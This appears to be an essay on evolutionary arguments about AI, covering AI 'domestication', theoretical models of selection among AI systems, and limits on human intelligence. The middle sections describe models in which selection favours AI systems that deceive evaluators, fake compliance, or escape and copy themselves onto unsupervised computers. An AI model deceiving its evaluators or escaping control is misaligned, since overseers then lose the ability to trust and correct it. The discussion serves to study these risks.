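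In biology, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since many choose their own mates. Boudry argues that AI systems are still domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. When a chatbot encourages suicide, its developer hurries to correct it. Some chatbots became so cautious that users complained they were boring.

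Boudry also denies that ruthless companies must make ruthless products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. Even hostile governments want weapons that obey them.

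Airline passengers are themselves at risk and hear about crashes, but Hendrycks's lawbreaking agent might harm people who are not its owner's customers, and the harm might stay hidden, just as a factory can pollute a river without losing buyers. Nuclear power is a weaker example of competition making an industry safe, because Boudry attributes much of its safety to public fear of radiation, and that fear also brought strict regulation. His examples show that people can make a competitive industry safe, but not that they will do so without outside pressure.

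The comparison with domestication would fail if people lost control over which systems are copied. Boudry accepts that superintelligent systems competing in a truly Darwinian environment might evolve a lust for dominance. His extreme example, from Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm*, is of millions of robots fighting for control of a walled factory, where the winners get to build more robots like themselves. People could also lose control in less dramatic ways. An agent might copy itself onto computers that nobody supervises, like a domestic animal that goes feral, or people might keep the formal right to choose but rely on AI systems both to design the candidates and to judge them.

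Darwin noticed another weakness of artificial selection. A breeder can act only on "external and visible characters", he wrote, while nature acts on the whole organism. If developers cannot distinguish an honest system from one that only looks honest, they will copy both. Three theoretical studies from 2026 examine what happens when people select AI systems but sometimes judge them wrongly.

### When AI systems design their successors

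Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their successors while people decide which to copy. Each program has a certain probability of designing each possible successor, and people cannot change these probabilities. People control copying by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. Genetic mutations are small and roughly reversible, but a program could design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as an infinite tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier program.

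A program's own fitness does not settle how well its descendants do. Their long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the factor by which they multiply per generation, averaged over a very long time. Because growth compounds, this is a geometric average:

lineage exponent = the limit of (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₜ)^(1/t) as t grows

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the lineage's mean fitness in successive generations. Suppose the mean fitness of one lineage alternates between 1 and 4, while that of another is always 2.2. The alternating lineage has the higher ordinary average, 2.5, but its exponent is √(1 × 4), or 2. After ten generations it has multiplied 1,024 times and the steady lineage about 2,656 times.

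Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because each program could design a slightly worse successor forever. Harris proves that mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve a good design even if the program's other successors are worse. But a high average does not guarantee safety, because a single bad program might cause a catastrophe.

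A program's high fitness also benefits people only if they reward the right qualities. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, selection favours deception as well as ability. Suppose an honest program scores 8 for ability, while a deceptive one scores 7 for ability and gains another 2 by deceiving its evaluators. If successors inherit these scores, the deceptive lineage multiplies by 9 in each generation and the honest one by 8. After ten generations the deceptive lineage is more than three times as large, even though people control all the copying.

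Harris suggests choosing which AI systems to copy by their performance on a well-defined computing task rather than by human judgement. This removes the reward for deceiving a human evaluator, but a system can be good at such a task and still be dangerous, or it can tamper with the scoring. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems and assumes that they do not adapt their designs to how people behave, though more capable systems might do both.

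### When a test decides which models spread

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) assumes that evaluators control copying through a test. Each simulated model has a collection of "beliefs", each with one number for how much it helps on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it helps on the test but does harm. Models that score well contribute more copies to the next generation. The good or harm they do affects copying only as far as it correlates with the score.

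If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation ρ between them, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection begins is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The share of beliefs that raise the test score but are harmful is 25 per cent when the test is unrelated to real value, about 10 per cent when the correlation between the two (ρ) is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. With an uninformative test, selection in the simulations raised this share from 25 to about 35 per cent, because selection removes beliefs that lower the score and half of those that remain are harmful.

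In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive groups. When 10 per cent came from the deceptive group, about 32 per cent of beliefs were deceptive by the end. Selection probably did not cause all of that increase, because the neutral group probably included beliefs that helped a little on the test and did a little harm.

Eicher also tried several remedies. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs slightly reduced the good the models did. Gradually making the evaluators better at recognising real value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with random mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and increasing real value while leaving test scores about the same. Without mutation, the population can soon consist of copies of a few models, so even a better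 test has few different models to choose between.

These results come from a simulation in which beliefs act independently, and nobody has checked the numbers against real AI systems. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so we cannot tell whether all three are necessary. The simulation also assumes that the evaluators improve, which may be the hardest part in practice.

### When helping people helps AI spread

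In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they depend on us. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when natural selection would lead to this outcome. In their main model, people influence but do not fully control the copying of AI systems. The systems can use their own earnings to pay for new copies, and people can add to this by rewarding them in normal times and repairing them after failures.

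Copies that share the same software and inherited behaviour form a lineage, so one failure can hit all of them. An aligned copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people. A self-directed copy spends everything on producing more copies, and in normal times it produces m of them. People help an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. In normal times that help is a reward worth a fraction B of m. After a failure, human repair is worth H copies, and the lineage's own ability to repair itself is worth A. The average number of copies in the next generation is then:

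| | Normal times | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned copy | m(1 − c + sB) | sH + A |
| Self-directed copy | m(1 + (1 − s)B) | (1 − s)H + A |

In normal times the aligned copy does at least as well as the self-directed one if

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If s is above one half, the aligned copy also receives more repair after a failure. When both conditions hold, selection favours full alignment. Suppose helping people uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources. If people direct their help correctly 80 per cent of the time (s = 0.8), the reward has to be at least 0.1/0.6, or about 17 per cent of normal output. If they do so only 55 per cent of the time (s = 0.55), it has to be at least 100 per cent.

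Selection can favour some alignment even if people don't reward it in normal times, because aligned copies can help a lineage survive failures. If a lineage cannot repair itself and people repair only helpful copies, a wholly self-directed lineage will disappear at the first failure. Suppose failures happen in 2 per cent of generations and alignment again reduces fitness by 10 per cent. Lo and Zhao's formula then gives a best aligned share of 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent, if people always identify helpful copies correctly. The share falls to zero if they are right less than about 86 per cent of the time. It also falls to zero, however accurate people are, once the lineage can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can.

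Butler's hope therefore requires both dependence and people who help the right systems. Identifying those systems takes effort, and since everyone benefits, each person has an incentive to leave the work to others. Selection may also favour too little alignment for people to survive. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, which differed only in when failures occurred, the human population reached lasting growth within ten human generations in only 52 per cent of runs.

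Lo and Zhao also study the period when people can restrict copying directly, as they largely can today. An AI system might then comply, carry on serving itself, fake compliance, or escape and spread outside human control. In their example, complying reduces a system's copies by 10 per cent, faking compliance by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Evaluators make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, but fakers always fool them. If a system that fails the evaluation loses 30 per cent of its copies, a compliant system keeps 0.9 × 0.97, or about 87 per cent on average, and a faker keeps 85 per cent. With a 90 per cent penalty, the faker still keeps 85 per cent, but the compliant system keeps only 0.9 × 0.91, or about 82 per cent, because it loses far more copies when evaluators fail it by mistake. Real compliance is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

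Alignment can also disappear after direct control ends. If people then help systems at random, and fully aligned systems leave 5 per cent fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones, the ratio of aligned to self-directed copies shrinks each generation. After 50 AI generations, it falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8 per cent, of its starting value. Fifty AI generations might pass in a single human one.

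Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because most of the quantities are hard to estimate. The insurance result leaves out rewards in normal times, so helping people only slows an AI system's spread until a failure strikes. Today's commercial models are often closer to the case where rewards make up for that slowdown, since people pay to run copies that they find useful. Leaving out rewards is more realistic for help that nobody pays for, or for a future in which AI systems can support themselves financially without human customers.

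## Why are humans not more intelligent already?

Human intelligence, like helpfulness in Lo and Zhao's model, could evolve only if its benefits outweighed its disadvantages. It helped our ancestors hunt, make tools and deal with rivals, so we might expect selection to have made people far cleverer than they are. Since this didn't happen, perhaps we are already close to a limit. This is the evolutionary optimality challenge applied to intelligence as a whole.

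Three different things could have stopped human intelligence from increasing further. Physics might rule out minds much better than ours, or it might rule them out only in brains made of living cells. Or better brains may have been possible all along, but people who had them left fewer descendants because the disadvantages outweighed the benefits in the conditions of the time. A physical limit on all minds would apply to machines too. An evolutionary tradeoff would apply to machines only if they had the same disadvantages, and most of the known obstacles to greater human intelligence are tradeoffs of this kind.

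### Food

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, according to Bostrom and colleagues. Gram for gram, it uses about 12 times as much energy as the rest of the body. In someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, the brain uses about 400. A brain 10 per cent larger would need about 40 more, less than the energy in half a banana.

A larger brain would need more food. Most people in rich countries could easily get it, but hunter-gatherers often went short of food, and would have had to spend longer looking for it or give up energy needed elsewhere in the body. It is hard for the body to save energy, because the brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together account for 70 per cent of what it uses at rest. Animals tend to have smaller brains for their size where food is hard to get and thinking brings little benefit, as with bats that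 hunt in open places.

Selection stops enlarging a brain when a further increase would harm reproduction as much as it helps, which can happen long before larger brains stop working better. As an invented example, suppose a 10 per cent increase in brain size would help people raise 3 per cent more children, a second such increase 2 per cent more, and a third 1 per cent more. Suppose too that needing extra food for each increase would reduce the number of children they raise by 1.5 per cent. Selection would favour the first two increases but not the third. If food became plentiful and the reduction fell to 0.5 per cent, selection would favour the third as well, although nothing about brains had changed.

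A larger brain would raise a baby's energy needs by a much larger proportion than an adult's. A newborn's brain uses about 60 per cent of the baby's energy, so making it 10 per cent larger would raise the baby's needs by about 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for an adult. The mother has to supply that energy from her own food during pregnancy and breastfeeding.

### Birth and childhood

The usual explanation for why babies' heads are not larger is that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, while giving birth to a large-brained baby requires a wide one. Bostrom and colleagues accept this account and point out that caesarean sections now partly remove the constraint.

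In 2012, the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and her colleagues challenged the idea that human babies are born early because hips wide enough for a larger head would hinder walking. A newborn chimpanzee's brain is about 40 per cent of its adult size, while a human baby's is less than 30 per cent. They calculated that a birth canal about three centimetres wider would let human babies be born at the same stage of brain growth as chimpanzees, and they found little evidence that wider hips make walking less efficient. They suggested instead that pregnancy ends when the foetus is about to need more energy than its mother can provide. People can sustain only a little over twice their resting energy use for months at a time, and women come close to that limit by the end of pregnancy.

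If Dunsworth is right, energy is again the main limit on the size of newborns, and caesareans do less to relax that limit than Bostrom and colleagues suppose. But the pelvis must matter to some extent, because obstructed labour still kills mothers and babies in places without surgery.

A baby could also be born with a small head and grow more afterwards. But a longer childhood makes it more likely to die before it can have children. If 2 per cent of children died each year, three extra years of childhood would leave about 6 per cent fewer adults. Bostrom and colleagues note that slow maturation was far riskier for our ancestors than it is for us, so this disadvantage too has shrunk.

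### Slow signals and slow behaviour

Some of the brain's shortcomings come from what it is made of. Nerve fibres carry signals at between about 1 and 100 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres through the brain. In the same time, a signal in an optical fibre travels about 2,000 kilometres.

Nerve fibres carry signals much more slowly than physics allows, which makes it hard to improve a brain simply by enlarging it. Thicker fibres are faster, and in fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter. A brain twice as wide would have eight times the volume and could hold eight times as many cells. Its long fibres would have to cover twice the distance, so to keep delays the same they would need to be twice as fast, and therefore twice as thick. Each would then be twice as long with four times the cross-section,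 and take up eight times the space. Eight times as many of these fibres would need 64 times the space, but the brain would have only eight times the room. A larger brain therefore has longer delays or sparser connections between its distant parts.

People's behaviour is slow too. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks involving typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people usually produce or use only about 10 bits of relevant information per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that researchers can estimate the rate for typing by multiplying characters per second by the information in each character. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each carries only about one bit.

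The measure counts only what changes the outcome. Pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing because the text stays the same, even though controlling a finger takes a lot of computation. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how much the brain computes. Better equipment wouldn't necessarily raise it much, either. Zheng and Meister say, half in jest, that someone typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels may eventually communicate about as fast as someone making a phone call.

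Nobody has established why the rate is so low. It could reflect a limit of brains, or our ancestors may have gained little from acting faster. Either way, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second, or about 400 characters, reaches roughly 400 bits a second by the same measure, which doesn't account for the quality of the text.

### Do larger brains work better?

The argument from costs assumes that a larger brain would have brought some benefit. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4. The latest large review, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), found a lower correlation of 0.24 across 194 independent samples totalling more than 26,000 people.

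The standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, is 15 points for IQ. If the correlation between brain size and IQ is 0.24, the newer figure, people whose brains are one standard deviation (roughly 10 per cent) larger than average score 3.6 points higher on average (0.24 × 15). With the older figure of 0.4, the difference would be 6 points. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that is associated with brain size, which is about 6 per cent for the newer figure and 16 per cent for the older one.

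The estimates differ partly because researchers include different studies. *Brain Volume and Intelligence* argues for about 0.40 on the grounds that better intelligence tests give stronger correlations. Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis under many reasonable choices of data and method. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. They also found signs that researchers had reported strong results more often than weak ones. A single large sample avoids some of these problems, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 middle-aged and older people in Britain. The evidence best supports a figure in the mid-0.20s, although good tests may well give a somewhat higher one.

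Such a correlation does not prove that larger brains make people cleverer. Children from richer families might have larger brains because they eat better, and score higher because they go to better schools. Lee, McGue and colleagues therefore compared siblings, in a sample of 1,022 people, and found that those with larger brains tended to score higher. The correlation was weaker, at 0.18 after they corrected for measurement error, but siblings share most of their upbringing, so family wealth cannot easily explain it.

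Brain size clearly explains only part of the differences in intelligence. Men have larger brains than women on average, but their average test scores hardly differ. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, which covers nearly 39,000 people, finds that some measures of the wiring between brain regions correlate with test scores about as strongly as brain size does. If a 10 per cent larger brain added only three or four IQ points, but meant that babies needed more food and births were more dangerous, selection may have done little to favour it.

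### Gains in one ability, losses in another

Greater intelligence might also weaken some other mental ability. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that too much of an ability can worsen performance on the task it serves and impair other abilities. They reject the assumption behind many cognitive drugs that more memory or more focus is always better.

Their example of harm within one task is persistence. Picture a woman picking berries who needs five minutes to walk from one bush to the next. After t minutes at a bush she has picked a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries, so she picks quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Counting the walk, her average per minute is

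(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

Her average is highest if she leaves after about 2.9 minutes, when she has picked 83 per cent of the berries. It is 28 per cent lower if she leaves after one minute and 36 per cent lower if she stays for ten. Similarly, someone working on a problem reaches a point where it is better to try another approach. A drug that makes people persist for longer should help those who give up too soon and hinder those who already stop at the right time.

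Some experiments fit this prediction. In one, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, which tested people on finding a word that links three others, amphetamine helped those who had done badly and impaired those who had done well. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because people who score near the top of an easy test have little room to improve, and people who happen to do unusually well or badly once tend to score closer to average the next time.

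Improving one ability is likely to weaken others if they draw on the same limited resources. Suppose a brain divides 100 units between two abilities, and performance in each is the square root of the units it gets. An even split gives 7.1 for each. Moving 20 units from one to the other raises the favoured ability to 8.4 and lowers the other to 5.5, so the loss is larger than the gain. Hills and Hertwig expect the loss to exceed the gain for any pair of traits that selection has already balanced.

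Their evidence includes a Russian man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. He complained that he was bad at recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. They also mention savants, who have one spectacular skill and perform poorly elsewhere, and healthy people who showed savant-like skills after researchers temporarily suppressed part of their brains. These cases show that such trade-offs can occur, but researchers study unusual people because their abilities are so uneven.

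In the general population, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what a simple trade-off between abilities predicts. Hills and Hertwig's view could still be right, because people may differ in the total resources they have to divide among abilities. Similarly, money spent on a house cannot also buy a car, yet people with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars because they are richer. But we would still have to explain why everyone doesn't have the larger total.

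Humans are not more intelligent partly because harmful mutations keep appearing and selection takes time to remove them. *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* describes a study of 14,133 people in Sweden, Estonia and Finland. Each very rare, damaging mutation in an important gene was associated with about three months less education, and the effect was more than twice as large for genes that are particularly active in the brain. A person without these mutations would probably do better without giving anything up. The trade-off account is therefore convincing for traits such as how long people persist, but much less convincing for the general level of human ability.

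### What genes show about room for improvement

Geneticists find that thousands of common genetic variants make small differences to human intelligence, which we would not expect if it were already as high as brains allow. They study these variants with a polygenic score, which adds up the variants a person carries, each weighted by its estimated effect on a trait. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used a score with 620,000 genetic markers. It accounted for 3.74 per cent of the differences in education among 46,079 Icelanders, while the strongest single variant accounted for 0.10 per cent.

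An invented example shows how much room this could leave. Suppose 1,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and the helpful version of each makes up half of all copies. Everyone inherits two copies, so the average person has 1,000 helpful copies out of a possible 2,000, and the standard deviation is

√(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 22

Only about one person in 250,000 would have 1,100 or more of the 2,000 helpful variants, and someone with 1,100 would still lack 900. Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up in a person with far more helpful variants than anyone has ever had. Some of those variants may also do harm elsewhere in the body. But the example makes it unlikely that the average person is anywhere near the highest intelligence that human genes could produce.

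Ancient DNA can show whether selection was still acting on such variants in the recent past. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and of 6,438 living people. Because migration can change how common a variant is without any selection, the researchers tested whether when a person lived helped to predict their variants, after allowing for how closely that person was related to everyone else in the sample.

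Over 10,000 years, the average polygenic score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations (standard error 0.12), and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the increase happened more than about 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection, so the change was probably not mainly in brain size. The genetic score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 over the same period, which is evidence against the idea that variants linked to higher test scores necessarily increased the risk of psychosis.

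If the score accounts for 5 per cent of the variance in test results, one standard deviation of it corresponds to √0.05 × 15, or about 3.4 IQ points. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score then corresponds to about 2.5 points, rather than the 11 points that a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in intelligence would be. The total genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many variants. It also might not have been an increase in intelligence at all, if the variants had different effects on people who lived in Stone Age villages.

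In twentieth-century Iceland, selection instead acted against genetic variants associated with more education. Kong and colleagues found that the average genetic score for education fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade among people born between 1910 and 1990. For each additional standard deviation in the score, women had 0.084 fewer children and men had 0.054 fewer, mainly because people with high scores started families later. The link between score and number of children disappeared when the researchers left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger. People with higher scores were more likely to survive to the end of the study, so the variants do not seem to have harmed their health.

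If the Icelandic decline continued at that rate, it would undo the 10,000-year rise in the schooling score in about 630 years. There is little reason to expect it to continue that long. Progress Educational Trust's *education genes linked to lower fertility are declining* includes the objection that natural selection has to act consistently over many generations, and the Icelandic data cover about three. The effect on people is also tiny. One standard deviation of the score corresponds to about two-thirds of a year of education, so a fall of 0.010 amounts to two or three days per decade. Kong and colleagues think the whole genetic component may be falling two to three times as fast as the part their score captures, which would raise the figure to between 10 and 23 days. That is still far less than improvements in schools can add.

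The effects of these variants also depend on where and when people live. *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary* finds that genetic scores developed elsewhere predict education about as well in Hungary as in England, or slightly worse. Genetic differences seemed to matter somewhat more for Hungarians who finished school after the fall of communism, although the sample was too small to be sure. If a change of government can alter what a score predicts, the invention of writing, money and schools could have altered it far more. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education itself acted in opposite directions on men and women, as studies in several other countries have found.

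The scores partly reflect the homes people grew up in, as well as their own biology. Parents with many education-linked variants may create a home that helps their children do well at school, even if the children do not inherit those variants. Akbari and colleagues checked for this with studies that compare family members and still found weak evidence of selection on the schooling score. They also replicated the result using effects measured in East Asia, which makes it unlikely that ancient European migrations explain it. But they warn that variants linked to test scores overlap heavily with variants linked to diabetes and body fat, so selection may have been acting on traits related to diet. For the same reasons, a difference in average scores between two populations is not good evidence of a genetic difference in ability.

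The genetic evidence therefore supports only the claim that variants associated with higher test scores today were still becoming more common a few thousand years ago, and that this trend changed direction when people's way of life changed. We would expect this if human intelligence reflects a shifting balance of advantages and disadvantages.

### Which of these constraints would a machine share?

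A machine does not have to be born or find food, and once developers have trained one network they can copy it in minutes. Machines do need electricity, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 human brains. Running one at that power for a year takes about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly 600 dollars at 10 cents each. A data centre owner can pay for thousands of these chips, whereas a hunter-gatherer could not simply get enough food to power a second brain.

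Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the H100's processor has an area of only about eight square centimetres. Engineers have to remove the heat with fans or liquid, which limits how tightly they can pack the chips.

Communication delay affects machines too, because their parts work much faster than neurons, as do their signals. A chip running at two billion cycles per second completes a cycle in the time light takes to travel 15 centimetres. A signal sent through 100 metres of optical fibre arrives about 1,000 cycles later. Designers therefore try to place chips that exchange a lot of data close together, which makes the heat harder to remove.

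| Constraint | In humans | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | The head has to fit through the pelvis, and the mother has to feed a growing foetus | Does not apply |
| Food | The brain takes about 20 per cent of the body's energy, from food that often ran short | Does not apply |
| Maturation | Children depend on adults for years and may die before they reproduce | Does not apply; training takes time, but copies are ready at once |
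| Energy cost | About 20 watts | Applies, but the owner can buy more power |
| Heat | Blood has to carry away about 20 watts | Applies, and restricts how tightly chips can be packed |
| Communication delay | Signals travel at 1 to 100 metres per second | Applies; signals are far faster, but so are the parts waiting for them |
| Speed of behaviour | About 10 bits per second | Does not apply at that rate |
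| Trade-offs between abilities | A fixed brain has to share its resources | Applies to a system of fixed size, but developers can build a larger one |
| When to stop trying | Too much persistence wastes time, as does too little | Applies |

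## What does the gap between apes and humans show?

Most of what kept human intelligence from rising further would not limit a machine. People also argue from how far it did rise. Six million years after their lineages split, humans and chimpanzees still have much the same organs and mostly the same genes, but only humans have been to the Moon. If such a modest biological change made so much difference, machines that think only modestly better than us might differ from us as much as we differ from chimpanzees.

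In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that humans are probably the least intelligent species able to start a technological civilisation. He argued that a civilisation can develop in a few thousand years, but natural selection usually takes far longer to improve a brain. The first species clever enough to start a civilisation would therefore do so before it evolved to be much cleverer.

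However, people with brains about as large as ours lived for roughly 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Something besides intelligence must have been missing, perhaps a stable climate, a dense enough population or enough accumulated knowledge, so we may be well above the minimum. Bostrom's remark is still a good reason not to assume we are near the maximum.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks the gap between apes and humans comes mostly from better brain algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information, and less from size, although our brains are about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. He reasons that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to make a human, it should have taken much less time. Since the better algorithms did not need a brain 100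 times larger, he expects that an AI could also make large gains on existing computers.

He also argues that extra thinking kept bringing benefits as our ancestors evolved, since their brains grew. If more thinking had brought little benefit, selection should have favoured a smaller brain when a mutation let it do the same work with, say, 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20.

This inference assumes that energy did not become easier to get, since that change alone can favour a larger brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors may have overcome an energy constraint that still limits brain size in other apes. Cooking, which makes food easier to digest, is one proposed explanation.

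### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of cells in a brain by dissolving it into a liquid and counting the nuclei in a small sample. Her method gives an average of about 86 billion neurons for the human brain. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer, which is important for language and planning.

Her counts show that brains scale differently in different groups of mammals. Larger rodents have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so a primate brain twice as heavy has about twice as many neurons. The human brain fits this pattern. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes it as a scaled-up primate brain, with about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's.

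These neuron counts are uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) puts the human total between 61 and 99 billion, or about two to three and a half times a gorilla's. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each study, some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. Part of that variation is probably measurement error. But if healthy people really differ by a factor of two, the number of neurons alone is unlikely to explain why people have language and apes do not.

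Comparisons with larger animals raise a similar difficulty. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. That leaves only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, so the human cortex has far more neurons than an elephant's. But another group estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons, roughly twice as many as humans have. Pilot whales have no technology, but it would be very hard to build any with flippers.

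If the human advantage came just from enlarging a primate brain, AI developers might produce a similar leap by enlarging a network, without any new ideas. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024, tripling every eight or nine months. The models improved a lot, but no single tripling produced a change like the one from ape to human. This is weak evidence, because training computation and neurons are different quantities. Neuron counts also don't show how the cells are connected, so Yudkowsky could be right about algorithms even though the human brain follows the usual primate pattern.

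### Children and apes take the same tests

Another explanation for the gap is that humans are unusually good at learning from one another. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children should have done better on all the tasks if humans are more intelligent in general, but mainly on the social ones if humans evolved specifically to learn from others.

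Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. In the physical ones they had to follow a reward as it moved between hiding places, judge quantities or work out causes. In the social ones they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying to do.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
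| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Finding a reward from another's cues | 84% | 63% | 65% |

A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, so the tie on the physical tasks counts against the idea that a larger brain improves every ability. But each average depends heavily on a single task. Copying a solution, which took just three trials, makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. The tie on the physical tasks depends partly on the stick task, which each participant tried once. Without that task, the children did better than the chimpanzees at understanding causes, by about 80 per cent to 63.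 Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human skill may be a broader ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

Critics have concentrated on how the apes lived and who tested them. In a letter to the journal *Science*, de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) pointed out that apes do learn socially when the demonstrator is another ape they know, or a human they have bonded with. In the 2007 study, a human tested everyone, so only the children learned from their own species. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, added that the children had spent their lives among people who point at things, while most apes in such studies have not. In an earlier experiment on pointing, two apes raised by humans did about as well as the children tested with them. The apes in the 2007 study also differed from the children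 in age, ranging from 3 to 21 years old.

Tomasello and Call, who both worked on the 2007 study, responded to similar criticism in 2008. They replied that nobody has shown that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and noted that apes raised by humans may even have more. But that possibility supports Leavens's point that upbringing matters.

The tests may also be too crude to measure the abilities that separate apes from other animals. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored largely like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, which have far smaller brains. The 2007 study is therefore good evidence that human two-year-olds are much better than captive apes at learning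 from people, but it does not show how much of the difference is genetic.

### Knowledge that outlives its owners

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success mainly to knowledge accumulated over many generations. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there and ate a fern called nardoo, which is toxic unless prepared properly. Burke and Wills had equally good brains but lacked this local knowledge, so they ate nardoo without fully preparing it, and both died.

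Culture might also explain why our brains grew. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* contrasts two theories of how this growth could have reinforced itself. On the Machiavellian theory, people needed ever larger brains to outwit rivals whose brains were also growing. On the cultural theory, good learners did better once there was more to learn, and they left more knowledge for the next generation.

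In 2004 Henrich used the Price equation to model how a population gains or loses a skill. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies fall short, but a few happen to be better than the original. From one generation to the next, the best person's skill changes by

β(0.577 + ln N) − α

Here N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much copies vary. If a skill is so difficult that α is nine times β, the population needs about 4,550 learners to keep it. With 100,000 learners the skill improves, while with 4,000 it slowly declines, even though people in both populations are equally intelligent.

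Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and he argued that Tasmanians had lost skills such as making bone tools because their population was small. Archaeologists dispute both how much the Tasmanians lost and whether the small population was the cause.

If culture explains most of the gap, the Moon landing is poor evidence about what a slightly better individual mind could do. The cultural explanation also suggests that AI already has much of the human advantage, since language models learn from what people have written. Pope makes a related argument against the sharp left turn, which is that learning to accumulate knowledge may be a gain that a species, or a kind of machine, can make only once.

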